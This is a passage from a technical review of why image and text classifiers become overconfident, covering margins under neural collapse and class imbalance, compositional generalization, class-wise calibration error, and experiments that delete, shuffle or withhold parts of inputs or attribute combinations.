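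Margins are therefore equal across classes. Suppose the features of each training example equal its class average, the weight vectors are a common multiple of those averages, and no class has an advantage from its intercept. The correct class then has some logit $c$, and every other class has the logit $-c/(K-1)$. Every training example, whatever its class, has the true-class margin $m=cK/(K-1)$ and the confidence $1/(1+(K-1)e^{-m})$. Further training raises $m$ equally for all classes.

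*Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (2020) offers a partial explanation. It replaces the network with a simpler model in which the optimizer can place the last-layer features anywhere, and neural collapse still occurs. If the classes are equally large and the features are unconstrained, the loss is symmetric across classes.

The prediction depends on neural collapse, which, according to *Linguistic Collapse* (2024), requires the same number of examples in each class, at most one more class than feature dimensions, and training that continues past zero error towards zero loss. The prediction also applies only to training examples, so the features of a cow on sand may not be close to the average for cows if every cow in training stood on grass.

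### How much margins vary in practice

The margins that *ADS-C* measured vary widely around their medians across evaluation images. The table adds the 10th and 90th percentiles. Its last column gives the highest confidence possible with a margin at the 10th percentile, which is the confidence a classifier with only two classes would have at that margin.

| Dataset | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Highest confidence at the 10th percentile |
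|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.7 | 5.5 | 15.0 | 0.67 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 1.1 | 8.3 | 17.0 | 0.75 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.9 | 14.4 | 21.0 | 0.98 |

If the evaluation images had collapsed perfectly onto equally spaced class averages, all the numbers in each row would be the same. Unequal class sizes can't explain the spread, because all three datasets are balanced. But the percentiles pool all the images, so they don't show how much of the spread is between classes rather than within them. They also don't rule out collapse on the training images.

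Margins can differ between classes because some classes are more similar than others. Suppose the features are fixed and each class has one training example: a cow at $(1,1)$, a horse at $(1,-1)$ and a camel at $(-4,0)$. Gradient descent converges in direction to the maximum-margin solution, which has weight vectors $(\tfrac16,\tfrac12)$ for the cow, $(\tfrac16,-\tfrac12)$ for the horse and $(-\tfrac13,0)$ for the camel. The cow and the horse each get a margin of 1, and the camel gets a margin of 2. If training triples these logits, the confidence is 0.91 for the cow and the horse and 0.995 for the camel.

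The classes here are equally large, so the difference in margins comes only from the positions of the features. A network that can still change its features could move the cow and the horse apart, as neural collapse predicts. The difference is therefore more likely to persist when the earlier layers are frozen or training stops before the features settle.

### What unequal class sizes do to margins

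Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025), in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, analyse a linear classifier on fixed features, as when a practitioner freezes a pretrained network and retrains only its last layer. Their model has two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and draws the features from

$$x\mid y\sim N(y\mu,\,I_d)$$

so that each class is a round cloud of points in $d$ dimensions, centred on $\mu$ or $-\mu$. The minority class, $+1$, makes up a share $\pi<\tfrac12$ of the $n$ training examples. Both $n$ and $d$ grow without limit while the ratio $n/d$ stays fixed. When that ratio is below a certain threshold, the training data are almost certain to be linearly separable, and the analysis then concerns the maximum-margin classifier with weights of length one.

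On test data, the true-class margin is distributed as

$$m_{\text{test}}=\rho\|\mu\|+y\beta_0+G$$

where $G$ is a standard normal variable, $\rho$ is the cosine of the angle between the learned weights and $\mu$, and $\beta_0$ is the intercept. On training data it is distributed as $\max\{\kappa,\,m_{\text{test}}\}$, where $\kappa$ is the smallest training margin. In effect, overfitting takes every margin that would have been below $\kappa$ and raises it to exactly $\kappa$. The intercept is negative under imbalance, which moves the minority class closer to the decision boundary, so more of its examples need raising.

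Lyu and colleagues plot an example with 10,000 training examples in 4,000 dimensions, $\|\mu\|=1.75$ and a minority share of 15%. Solving their limiting equations for these settings gives $\kappa\approx0.94$ and the following values.

| | Minority class | Majority class |
|---|---|---|
| Average training margin | 1.22 | 1.96 |
| Average test margin | 0.67 | 1.86 |
| Share of training margins raised to $\kappa$ | 61% | 18% |
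| Test error | 25% | 3% |

Training margins exceed test margins by an average of 0.55 in the minority class and 0.10 in the majority class, a ratio of 85 to 15. This difference follows from the equations, which make the total increase the same for both classes, so the smaller class gets a larger increase per example. Lyu and colleagues describe this as a shared budget for overfitting, in which the dimension limits the average squared increase over the whole training set, and raising the minority margins adds little to that average because the minority class has few examples.

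They found the same cut-off shape in real features. They trained linear classifiers on gene-activity measurements from single cells, and on features that pretrained networks had extracted from CIFAR-10 images of dogs and deer and from film reviews. The minority shares were 20%, 10% and 2%. In each case, the training logits fitted two normal distributions with their low ends piled up at the margin.

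These margins can make the classifier more overconfident when it predicts the minority class. The example fixes the length of the weights at one, but cross-entropy training keeps lengthening them on separable data. Suppose training continues until confidence is close to 1 on nearly every test input. About 81% of the inputs that the classifier assigns to the minority class belong to it, so confidence in those predictions is too high by about 0.19. About 96% of the inputs it assigns to the majority class belong to that class, so confidence is too high by only about 0.04.

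Lyu and colleagues also studied calibration directly, using the measure

$$E\left[\left(\hat p(x)-P(y=1\mid \hat p(x))\right)^2\right]$$

where $\hat p(x)$ is the predicted probability of the minority class. In simulations with 100 training examples in 200 dimensions, averaged over 100 runs, this error rose as the minority share fell. Larger simulations, with 1,000 examples in 500 dimensions, showed predicted probabilities that became more inflated as the imbalance grew.

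That result comes from a simulation, not a proof. The paper does prove that the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities rises with imbalance, but that error also rises when predictions become less informative, even if they stay calibrated.

The simulated classifiers had also undergone margin rebalancing, which requires the training margin for the minority class to be $\tau$ times as large as for the majority class. This shifts the intercept but does not change the direction of the weights. In the 15% example, the best value is $\tau\approx4.4$, which moves the intercept to zero and makes both test errors about 10%.

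Setting the intercept to zero corrects the unequal accuracies but creates its own calibration problem. The classifier gives inputs on the decision boundary a probability of 0.5 for the minority class, but only 15% of them belong to that class if the test set has the same class proportions as the training set. Some of the simulated rise in calibration error therefore comes from this correction, and the simulations don't separate its effect from that of overfitting.

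Rebalancing may still be necessary. When the imbalance becomes more extreme as the dimension grows, Lyu and colleagues find a range of moderate signal strengths in which the unadjusted classifier misclassifies nearly every minority example but almost no majority examples. A suitable $\tau$ brings the error on both classes close to zero.

The claims about more than two classes, or about clouds that are not round, are conjectures with some experimental support. The theory deals with small classes, not with rare attribute combinations inside a class. A few camels on grass among many camels on sand would probably have similarly inflated margins, but this is an inference. A combination that is missing from the training data has no training margins to inflate.

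### When margins carry over to new combinations

A training set can contain as many cows as camels and still have no cow on sand. Whether the margin on that combination will resemble the training margins depends on how the network represents animal and background.

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, start from features that a fixed network has computed. A linear readout, trained on those features, predicts the value of each attribute separately. They set three requirements for it:

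- **Divisibility:** for every combination of attribute values, some region of the feature space must produce that combination as the prediction.
- **Transferability:** after training on any permitted set of combinations, the readout must classify every attribute correctly on all combinations.
- **Stability:** readouts trained on different permitted sets must assign the same probabilities to every input.

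Transferability already implies divisibility, so the work is done by accuracy on all combinations and agreement between training sets.

Their main proposition covers $k$ attributes with two values each, which gives $2^k$ combinations. The training set can be any $2^{k-1}+1$ combinations, just over half, or one combination and the $k$ others that differ from it in a single attribute. With ten attributes, the first rule requires 513 of the 1,024 combinations and the second requires 11. With two attributes, both rules allow any three of the four combinations, as in the Waterbirds example with waterbirds on land left out.

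Under either rule, suppose gradient descent on the logistic loss trains the readout and all three requirements hold. Uselis and colleagues prove that the features $z_c$ of a combination $c=(c_1,\dots,c_k)$ must then satisfy

$$z_c=\sum_{i=1}^k u_{i,c_i},\qquad (u_{i,1}-u_{i,0})\perp(u_{j,1}-u_{j,0})\ \text{ for } i\neq j$$

The features are a sum of vectors, one for each attribute. Changing the animal always moves the features by the same step, at right angles to the step for changing the ground. Conversely, features with this structure meet all three requirements in the same setting.

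The proof relies on gradient descent converging to the maximum-margin solution. It uses training sets in which only one combination has a particular value of some attribute. That lone example must lie on the margin, so it scores $+1$ or $-1$ under the usual scaling. Stability means that every permitted training set gives the same solution, and any combination can be the lone example in one of them. Every combination therefore scores exactly $+1$ or $-1$, whatever its other attributes are, so the shortest line between the two classes joins combinations that differ in only one attribute. This gives the additive structure and the right angles.

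In this ideal geometry, a cow on sand gets the same margin as a cow on grass, even if the training data included no cows on sand. The classifier also labels it correctly, so its high confidence is justified.

A small change to the earlier two-cue example shows what happens when the cues' contributions are not at right angles. Let the ground contribute $(3,0)$ for grass and $(-3,0)$ for sand, and let the animal contribute $(e,1)$ for a cow and $(-e,-1)$ for a camel. The contributions always add, but they are at right angles only when $e=0$. Suppose the training set leaves out cows on sand, the readout has an intercept, and training stops when the smallest margin is 10. The logit for "cow" on the withheld combination is then $10\,(1-6e/(1+e^2))$.

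| Value of $e$ | Tilt away from a right angle | Logit for "cow" on a cow on sand | Prediction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 10 | Cow | 0.99995 |
| 0.1 | 6° | 4.1 | Cow | 0.983 |
| 0.25 | 14° | −4.1 | Camel | 0.984 |
| 0.5 | 27° | −14 | Camel | Above 0.999999 |

If the training set includes cows on sand and leaves out any one other combination, a cow on sand has a logit of 10 in every row. At a tilt of 6°, the classifier still labels the withheld combination correctly, but its confidence depends on which of the two training sets was used. At 14°, it gets the label wrong with nearly the same confidence as at 6°.

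More generally, when the additive, right-angled structure is missing, the proposition's assumptions imply that either some permitted training set leads to an error on some combination, or two permitted training sets lead to different probabilities for the same input. The proposition does not determine which failure will occur, how large it will be, or whether it will affect a practitioner's own training set. A difference in probabilities is also not the same as miscalibration, although at most one of the two can match the accuracy on a given group of inputs.

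The ideal geometry depends largely on the stability requirement, because perfect accuracy alone doesn't guarantee it. In an appendix, Uselis and colleagues construct features in the plane that have no additive decomposition, even though a linear readout can classify every combination correctly. The decision regions in such examples can be extremely thin, with boundaries that pass arbitrarily close to the data.

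They call exact stability an idealization and suggest that an approximate version may suit practice better. Exact stability is especially demanding for cross-entropy training because the logits keep growing, so two readouts stopped at different times will give different probabilities. The proof avoids this problem by using the rescaled maximum-margin solution. It also assumes that the network stays fixed while the readout is retrained on different combinations, whereas ordinary training changes both together on a single dataset.

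Large pretrained image models have this structure only in part. Uselis and colleagues scored models from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families on how well a sum of attribute vectors reproduced their features, where 1 is a perfect fit. The models scored 0.4 to 0.6, and random baselines 0.12 to 0.42. Steps for different attributes had an average cosine similarity of 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in a randomly initialized network and 0 for exact right angles.

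In the toy example, a cosine of 0.10 corresponds to the 6° tilt. This comparison is rough because the effect also depends on the relative sizes of the steps. When Uselis and colleagues trained linear readouts on 10% of the combinations and tested them on combinations left out of training, models with a more additive structure were more accurate. These accuracy tests provide no direct evidence about confidence.

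### What an average over classes hides

If margins or accuracies differ between classes, a single calibration figure can hide miscalibration on individual classes. Suppose a two-class model predicts "cow" and "camel" equally often, always with confidence 0.80. It is right 95% of the time when it predicts "cow" and 65% of the time when it predicts "camel". Overall accuracy is 80%, which matches the confidence, so the ECE is 0. But the model is underconfident by 0.15 when it predicts "cow" and overconfident by 0.15 when it predicts "camel".

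Equal margins do not prevent a classifier from being miscalibrated on each class. Both classes in the example have a confidence of 0.80, but their accuracies are 0.95 and 0.65. Temperature scaling can't fix this either, because it changes both confidences to the same new value and leaves the accuracies unchanged.

Class-wise calibration is a stricter standard. *Full-ECE* (2024) states it as the condition that, for every class $k$ and every probability $q$,

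$$P\left(y=k\mid p^{(k)}=q\right)=q$$

where $p^{(k)}$ is the probability that the model gives to class $k$. Among all inputs to which the model gives a 20% chance of being a camel, 20% should be camels, whether or not "camel" was the prediction. The class-wise calibration error sorts the $N$ inputs into $M$ bins separately for each class and averages the gaps:

$$\text{cw-ECE}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_{m,k}|}{NK}\,\left|A_{m,k}-C_{m,k}\right|$$

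Here $B_{m,k}$ is the set of inputs whose predicted probability for class $k$ falls in bin $m$, $A_{m,k}$ is the share of them that belong to class $k$, and $C_{m,k}$ is their average predicted probability for that class.

In the example, the classifier assigns a cow probability of 0.80 to half of the inputs, and 95% of those are cows. It assigns 0.20 to the other half, and 35% of those are cows. In both halves, the gap between the predicted probability and the actual share of cows is 0.15. The gaps for camels are the same size, so the class-wise error is 0.15.

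With more than two classes, class-wise calibration error can differ greatly from the gaps between confidence and accuracy for each predicted class. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) points out that the class-wise measure, unlike ordinary ECE, does not depend on which class the model predicts, so it also counts all the small probabilities given to unlikely classes. For example, if a model with 100 classes always gives its prediction a probability of 1 and is right 80% of the time, its confidence is 0.20 too high, but its class-wise error is only 0.004 because the measure averages over all 100 classes.

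Like ordinary ECE, class-wise ECE can be low because the predictions are uninformative. *Intra Order-preserving Functions for Calibration of Multi-Class Neural Networks* (2020) shows that on balanced data, dividing the logits by a very large number brings every probability close to $1/K$ and class-wise ECE close to 0. The paper recommends reporting class-wise ECE together with a proper scoring rule such as cross-entropy.

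Calibration methods can differ only slightly in measured error even when a statistical test separates them. *Beyond temperature scaling* (2019) gives an example in which the class-wise calibration error was 0.1857 after temperature scaling and 0.1795 after Dirichlet calibration, which adjusts the whole set of class probabilities. A test rejected the hypothesis that the temperature-scaled model was class-wise calibrated, with $p<0.0001$. For the Dirichlet-calibrated model, the test gave $p=0.016$, which rejects the hypothesis at the 0.05 significance level but not at 0.01.

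Grouping by class doesn't rule out cancellation within a class, for example between underconfidence on pictures with grass and overconfidence on pictures with sand.

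## Experiments that remove or rearrange the evidence

In the two-cue example, a classifier that lost one of two equally strong cues still gave its prediction a confidence of 0.993. Experimenters have looked for the same behaviour in trained networks by deleting or reordering parts of an input and checking whether the prediction stays the same and its confidence stays high.

### Questions cut to a few words

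Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, devised input reduction, a procedure that deletes words for as long as the model keeps its original prediction. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on the full text $x$ and record its prediction $y$ and the probability $f(y\mid x)$.
2. For each remaining word $x_i$, estimate its importance, $g(x_i)=f(y\mid x)-f(y\mid x_{-i})$, where $x$ is now the current text and $x_{-i}$ is that text without the word.
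3. Delete the least important word.
4. Run the model again. If it still predicts $y$, return to step 2. If not, put the last word back and stop.

Computing step 2 exactly takes one run of the model per word. Feng and colleagues approximated it with the gradient, which needs only one pass and led to the same deletions. To find shorter inputs, they added a beam search, which also tries deleting other words among the five least important.

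They applied this to three models. One finds the answer to a question in a passage (the SQuAD dataset), one predicts whether a premise entails, contradicts or is neutral towards a hypothesis (SNLI), and one answers questions about pictures (VQA). They removed words only from the question or hypothesis and left the passage, premise or picture unchanged. The table follows one SQuAD question. The passage states where the Panthers practised and that the Broncos practised at Stanford University. The model gives separate probabilities for where the answer starts and ends.

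| Question at each step | Confidence in the start | Confidence in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Where did practice the Super? | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Where did practice Super? | 0.93 | 0.90 |
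| did practice Super? | 0.40 | 0.50 |

"Broncos" was the first word removed because the model's confidence barely depended on it, even though the question has no single answer without it. Confidence stayed near 0.9 as the question was cut to four words. At three words, it fell by about half, but the model still answered "Stanford University".

Other inputs shrank to a single word. One SQuAD question became "did", and confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. An SNLI hypothesis became "dancing", and confidence fell from 0.977 to 0.706. On average, 1.5 words remained on SNLI and 2.3 on SQuAD and VQA. Confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on VQA.

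For each task, Feng and colleagues then gave crowd workers 200 examples that the models had got right. On SQuAD, the workers' F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, fell from 81 for full questions to 32 for reduced ones. On VQA, their accuracy fell from 76% to 41%. On SNLI, it fell from 76% to 28% for entailment, but only from 76% to 61% for contradiction and from 55% to 53% for neutral pairs. Some reduced hypotheses may therefore still have carried useful information, or the workers may have favoured certain labels when they guessed.

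Training had never penalized the models for being confident on inputs reduced to a few words. When Feng and colleagues continued training with an added reward for uncertain outputs on these reduced inputs, the average reduced SQuAD question grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words, and accuracy on ordinary questions did not fall.

### Confidence from 5% of the pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, ran a similar search on images. They trained three networks on whole CIFAR-10 images with cross-entropy. They then repeatedly masked the pixel whose removal least reduced confidence in the predicted class, until only 5% of the pixels remained, about 51 of 1,024.

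| Network | Accuracy on whole pictures | Accuracy on the selected 5% | Accuracy on a random 5% | Change in mean confidence, whole to selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% | +0.035 |
| ResNet-18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% | +0.016 |
| VGG-16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% | +0.012 |

Four people who tried to classify the selected pixels averaged 19% accuracy, while human accuracy on whole pictures is about 94%. Carter and colleagues call it overinterpretation when a network finds strong class evidence in regions with no features a person would consider meaningful.

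The same pattern appeared in Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet. It needed only 9% of a picture's pixels, on average, to reach a confidence of 0.9, and these pixels often lay near the border. For a picture of a pizza, they came mainly from the plate and the table. The number of pixels needed also varied by predicted class, which is consistent with margins that differ between classes.

### What these searches can establish

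Both searches select inputs that preserve the prediction, so they produce extreme cases by design. A ten-word question has 1,022 shorter versions, and there are more than $10^{86}$ ways to keep 51 of 1,024 pixels. Finding one confident version among so many is weak evidence about a typical damaged input. The random subsets are more typical, and the networks classified about 10% of them correctly, which is chance level for ten classes. To be calibrated on these subsets, the networks would have to spread their probability almost evenly over the classes, so confidence on random subsets would be a fairer test than confidence on selected ones.

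The searches also keep accuracy from falling. Input reduction never changes the prediction, so if the original answer still counts as correct, the model is right on as many reduced inputs as full ones. The gap between confidence and accuracy then changes by the same amount as average confidence. Judging from the table, this gap grew by about 0.035, 0.020 and 0.016 for the image classifiers, so by this measure calibration was only slightly worse on the selected inputs.

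The predictions look much worse when judged by what the remaining evidence supports, but some inputs, such as "Did practice Super?", then have no correct answer. Without correct answers, accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) are undefined. Human performance can't substitute for correct answers, because people may miss information that a few pixels contain.

Carter and colleagues tested for such information by training new networks on only the selected pixels. These networks reached 92.5%, 95.0% and 92.6% accuracy on the selected pixels of test pictures, while networks trained and tested on random subsets of pixels reached only 50% to 54%. Carter and colleagues conclude that the selected pixels contain valid statistical signals, and that the high confidence is not just a calibration fault.

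The way they selected the pixels weakens this argument. The procedure used the whole picture to choose the pixels that best supported the first network's prediction. The choice of pixels can therefore convey that prediction to the new network, even if the same pixels would be uninformative in a randomly masked picture. Carter and colleagues also found that a second ResNet-18, trained on whole pictures, classified only 25.8% of the first one's subsets correctly, which is consistent with either explanation.

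### Architectures differ on partial evidence

Counting the partial images on which a network stays confident is more informative than finding just one. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2024), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, divided each of 5,000 ImageNet photographs into 49 squares. For each network, they searched for minimal sets of squares that, with the rest of the image blurred, kept at least 90% of the probability the network had given its prediction on the full image. They then deleted more squares, one at a time, and counted the smaller sets that kept at least half of that full-image probability.

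| Network | Squares needed for 90% | Smaller sets that keep at least 50% |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 (convolutional) | 7.2 | 330 |
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 7.3 | 297 |
| ConvNeXt-T (newer convolutional design) | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T (transformer) | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S (transformer) | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, trained to imitate a convolutional network | 5.8 | 468 |
| ConvNeXt-T with smaller filters and layer normalization | 6.6 | 3,090 |
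| The same with batch normalization | 6.5 | 673 |

All of these networks can be confident when shown only about a seventh of a picture. As more of the picture disappears, the older convolutional networks lose confidence quickly, while ConvNeXt and the ordinary transformers lose it gradually.

Each extra square doubles the number of possible subsets, so a network that needs more squares can have a higher count for that reason alone. This matters little in the last two rows because the two networks need almost the same number of squares. Layer normalization rescales activations across a network's channels, whereas batch normalization rescales each channel separately. Jiang and colleagues suggest that batch normalization lets a few strong activations dominate the prediction.

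Models can differ greatly in their confidence on the same partly hidden picture. For one photograph of a sea snake, VGG-19 gave the correct class a probability of 0.05, ConvNeXt-T gave it 0.56 and Swin-T gave it 0.86. Jiang and colleagues conjecture that losing confidence gradually might make calibration easier. But they measured ratios of probabilities, which can't show whether a confidence of 0.5 on partial pictures matches the model's accuracy on them.

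### Fewer frames from the same video

An experimenter can avoid the selection problem by choosing the edit in advance and applying it to every input. Ortiz (2026) did this in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, using Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model that accepts pictures and text. The model answered 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos, first from 15 to 18 frames per video and then from only six. The original answer key still applies, so accuracy and calibration can still be measured.

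Ortiz recorded confidence in two ways, in separate runs. In one, the model wrote a number next to its answer. In the other, Ortiz took the probabilities of the five answer letters, rescaled them to sum to one and used the largest. The table gives the results for the letter probabilities and the gap between mean confidence and accuracy.

| Frames shown | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
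| 15 to 18 from the whole video | 82.4% | 0.871 | 0.047 |
| 6 from the whole video | 81.3% | 0.876 | 0.063 |
| 6 from the first half | 77.3% | 0.861 | 0.088 |
| 6 from the second half | 78.7% | 0.872 | 0.085 |

The written confidence hardly changed when two thirds of the frames were removed, leaving six. Its median stayed at 0.9 and its mean fell from 0.832 to 0.804, while accuracy fell from 76.4% to 72.6%. Ortiz concludes that the model's confidence does not track how much evidence it has.

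But a calibrated model should lower its confidence only as much as its accuracy falls, however many frames are removed. Ortiz acknowledges that videos are often repetitive, and six frames spread over the whole video were nearly enough to answer the questions. Among answers with a written confidence of at least 0.9, the error rate was 9.0% with all the frames and 8.8% with six. The half-video conditions are better evidence of miscalibration, because accuracy dropped by four or five points and the letter probabilities barely changed. Even there, the standard error of each accuracy is more than two points, so part of the increase in the gap between confidence and accuracy could be due to chance.

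Although the error rate was stable, accuracy changed in opposite directions for different kinds of question. Ortiz applied a confidence threshold of 0.71 and counted anything below it as unanswered. For questions about what is visible in the video, the model answered 81 of 100 in both conditions, but its accuracy on them fell from 92.6% to 86.4%. For questions about the order of events, the number it answered fell from 53 to 40, and accuracy rose from 83.0% to 92.5%. Each of these differences amounts to a few answers.

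Confidence therefore stayed high after a large cut in the input, as it had in input reduction, but most of the correct answers also stayed correct. Ortiz did not search for the most damaging frames to remove, so the experiment does not show whether input reduction would still make a current model answer confidently from one or two words.

### Evidence in a different order

Some image classifiers ignore the arrangement of parts by construction. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a network called BagNet that computes features $h_n$ from each of $N$ small patches separately. Leaving out constant terms, the logit for class $k$ is an average over the patches:

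$$z_k=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}w_k\cdot h_n$$

This formula does not depend on the order of the patches, so cutting a picture into pieces and shuffling them changes the logits only through the patches that straddle a cut. As Brendel and Bethge point out, five unconnected wheels would give such a model more evidence for "bike" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle.

The formula also shows how a classifier can be more confident on part of an input than on the whole. Suppose that, with two classes, half the patches have a margin of 30 for the predicted class and the other half have a margin of −10. The picture's margin is 10. Masking the second half raises the margin to 15 if blank patches favour neither class. A search that keeps deleting whatever supports the prediction least tends to find such cases.

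BagNet is a useful comparison because it is accurate. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, its top five guesses included the correct class for 87.6% of ImageNet pictures, so most of these pictures can be classified without knowing their overall layout. To test an ordinary network, Brendel and Bethge used an algorithm that scrambles a picture but roughly preserves its local texture. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people find many of the scrambled pictures hard to recognize. Deeper networks combined information over longer distances, and the scrambling algorithm does not work on them. These results concern accuracy and logits rather than confidence, but BagNet's formula guarantees that its confidence is preserved when patches are rearranged.

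Researchers have run similar tests on language models. *Analyzing Compositionality-Sensitivity of NLI Models* (2018) reports that models trained on SNLI and a related dataset lost only 2 to 3 points of accuracy when the words in their training sentences were shuffled. Removing the recurrent layers, which process words in sequence, lowered accuracy by 6 to 7 points. Since the words alone are enough to predict most of the labels, training puts little pressure on models to learn word order, and gradient starvation would reduce that pressure further.

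*Out of Order* (2020) measured confidence in models based on BERT, a pretrained language model, on five tasks that do not ask about grammar. Shuffling all the words in one sentence lowered average confidence by only about 2%. At least 75% of the correct predictions stayed correct, so up to a quarter may have become wrong. If the original labels still apply, accuracy may therefore have fallen much further than confidence. But a shuffled sentence may have no meaning, in which case it has no correct label.

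Swapping two nouns is a better test. It turns "the dog chased the cat" into "the cat chased the dog", which uses the same words and is still grammatical but means something different. The models in *Out of Order* hardly changed their predictions after such swaps, even though the correct answer often depends on who did what. But not all models ignore word order completely. *UnNatural Language Inference* (2021) compares language-inference models with a hypothetical one that gives every reordered example the same label as the original. None of the tested models matched it, and reordering the words sometimes improved performance.

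### Swapped properties in pictures and captions

In *CompoSET*, Delisle and Perona (2026) applied the swap test to pictures. They tested 22 encoders, which turn a picture and a caption into one vector each and score the match by the cosine of the angle between them. The benchmark has 80 synthetic scenes and 1,776 edited versions, each with a single change. A "modify" edit changes one object, for example by turning a red tin blue. A "swap" edit exchanges a property between two objects, so a red tin and a blue bottle become a blue tin and a red bottle.

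Each test involves the original picture $i_b$, the edited picture $i_f$ and their captions $c_b$ and $c_f$. With $s(c,i)$ for the cosine score, an encoder passes if both correct pairings beat both wrong ones:

$$\min\{s(c_b,i_b),\,s(c_f,i_f)\}>\max\{s(c_b,i_f),\,s(c_f,i_b)\}$$

Four random scores would pass a test one time in six (16.7%), while the best encoder passed 13.9%. Pass rates ranged from 17.2% to 52.4% on colour changes, but on colour swaps, 21 of the 22 encoders passed at most 5.8%. The other, DreamLIP, was trained with detailed captions and passed 18.6%. These encoders thus share the weakness that noun swaps exposed in BERT models, since they can detect a colour much better than they can assign it to the right object.

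Delisle and Perona interpret the very low scores on swaps as a systematic preference for the wrong assignment. A fixed preference for one caption would have the same effect, because an encoder that scores the same caption higher for both pictures fails every time, whichever caption it is. In their own analysis of an older benchmark, for example, the encoder CLIP B/32 chose the right caption for 90.7% of pictures in which "left of" was correct, but for only 11.2% of those in which "right of" was correct. It passed none of the paired tests, because the wording of the caption affected its scores more than the layout of the picture did.

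The scores are cosine similarities, not confidences, and converting them to confidences requires choosing a scale. DreamLIP had the largest margins on this benchmark, averaging 0.0175 when it chose the right caption. A softmax over the two captions would turn that margin into a confidence of 0.85 if the cosines were first multiplied by 100, but only 0.54 if they were multiplied by 10. Margins on the same scale can still be compared. On an older benchmark whose paired pictures show different scenes, margins for correct choices were around 0.04 to 0.06, so the encoders separate single edits less clearly.

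Delisle and Perona also tested three commercial models, none of them the newest, on 200 of the edits. These models compared the options directly instead of scoring each picture and caption separately. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 42.5% of the tests, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 13.0% and 12.0%. Gemini's choices depended heavily on the order of the options. It chose the right picture 76.5% of the time when that picture came first and 30.0% when it came second, so Delisle and Perona ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results.

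## Experiments that withhold combinations of attributes

Experimenters arrange the data in a grid, such as animal by ground, then train a classifier on some of the cells and test it on all of them. They can measure accuracy on the withheld combinations because the correct labels are still clear. A photograph of a cow on sand still shows a cow, whereas a shuffled sentence or a picture cut to a few pixels may have no correct label.

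Researchers usually report both average accuracy and worst-group accuracy. Average accuracy counts every test example equally, so the largest cells dominate it. Worst-group accuracy is the classifier's accuracy on the cell where it does worst.

Most benchmarks with labelled attributes have training examples in every cell. Mahajan and colleagues took five of them and deleted one cell from the training and validation data, leaving the test set unchanged. They repeated this for each cell and averaged the results. The table shows the results for a pretrained network trained with ordinary cross-entropy.

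| Dataset | Task and second attribute | Average accuracy, one cell withheld | Worst-group accuracy, one cell withheld | Worst-group accuracy, none withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Type of bird; background | 77.9% | 43.0% | 62.3% |
| CelebA | Blond or not; gender | 85.8% | 39.0% | 52.0% |
| MetaShift | Cat or dog; indoors or outdoors | 85.7% | 60.5% | 63.0% |
| MultiNLI | Relation between two sentences; negation words | 68.4% | 7.5% | 68.0% |
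| CivilComments | Toxic or not; demographic group mentioned | 80.4% | 55.9% | 61.0% |
| NICO++ | 60 classes; six contexts | 85.0% | 35.3% | 35.3% |

NICO++ already lacked training examples for 23 of its 360 cells, so its last two columns describe the same training data.

MultiNLI has the largest drop. When all six cells are present, ordinary training gets at least 68% accuracy on each. When one is withheld, worst-group accuracy falls to between 0% and 20%, depending on the cell. These six results average 8.7%, slightly more than the 7.5% in the summary. The worst group is probably the withheld one, although the results don't identify it.

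The last column is needed to separate the effect of withholding from other causes of failure. When Mahajan and colleagues gave CelebA three more attributes, making 32 cells, ordinary training had an average accuracy of 94.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 0.9%. But worst-group accuracy was 0% even when they withheld nothing, so a missing cell can't be the main reason it was so low.

### What low accuracy implies about confidence

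These figures are all accuracies. A brief search found no study that reports expected calibration error (ECE), or compares confidence with accuracy, on withheld combinations. Low accuracy alone doesn't show overconfidence, because a classifier that is often wrong may also be unsure.

With $K$ classes, a classifier's confidence (its largest predicted probability) is never below $1/K$, so the classifier must be overconfident on any combination of attributes where its accuracy is below $1/K$. When Mahajan and colleagues withheld blond women from CelebA, ordinary training gave an average accuracy of 87% and a worst-group accuracy of 4%. CelebA has two classes here, so confidence exceeded accuracy by at least 0.46 on the worst group. On MultiNLI, which has three classes, the gap on the worst group is at least about 0.25 on average. On CivilComments, which has two classes, worst-group accuracy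 averages 55.9%. This is above $1/2$, so the same argument gives no such bound on the average gap.

An artificial example from the same work allows an exact calculation. Two attributes $z_1$ and $z_2$ each equal $+1$ or $-1$, and an input $x=(x_1,x_2)$ comes from a round normal distribution with variance 1, centred on $(z_1,z_2)$. Training uses three cells equally often and leaves out $(-1,-1)$. The best possible classifier for this training distribution has the following log-odds for $z_1=+1$:

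$$2x_1+\log\left(1+e^{-2x_2}\right)$$

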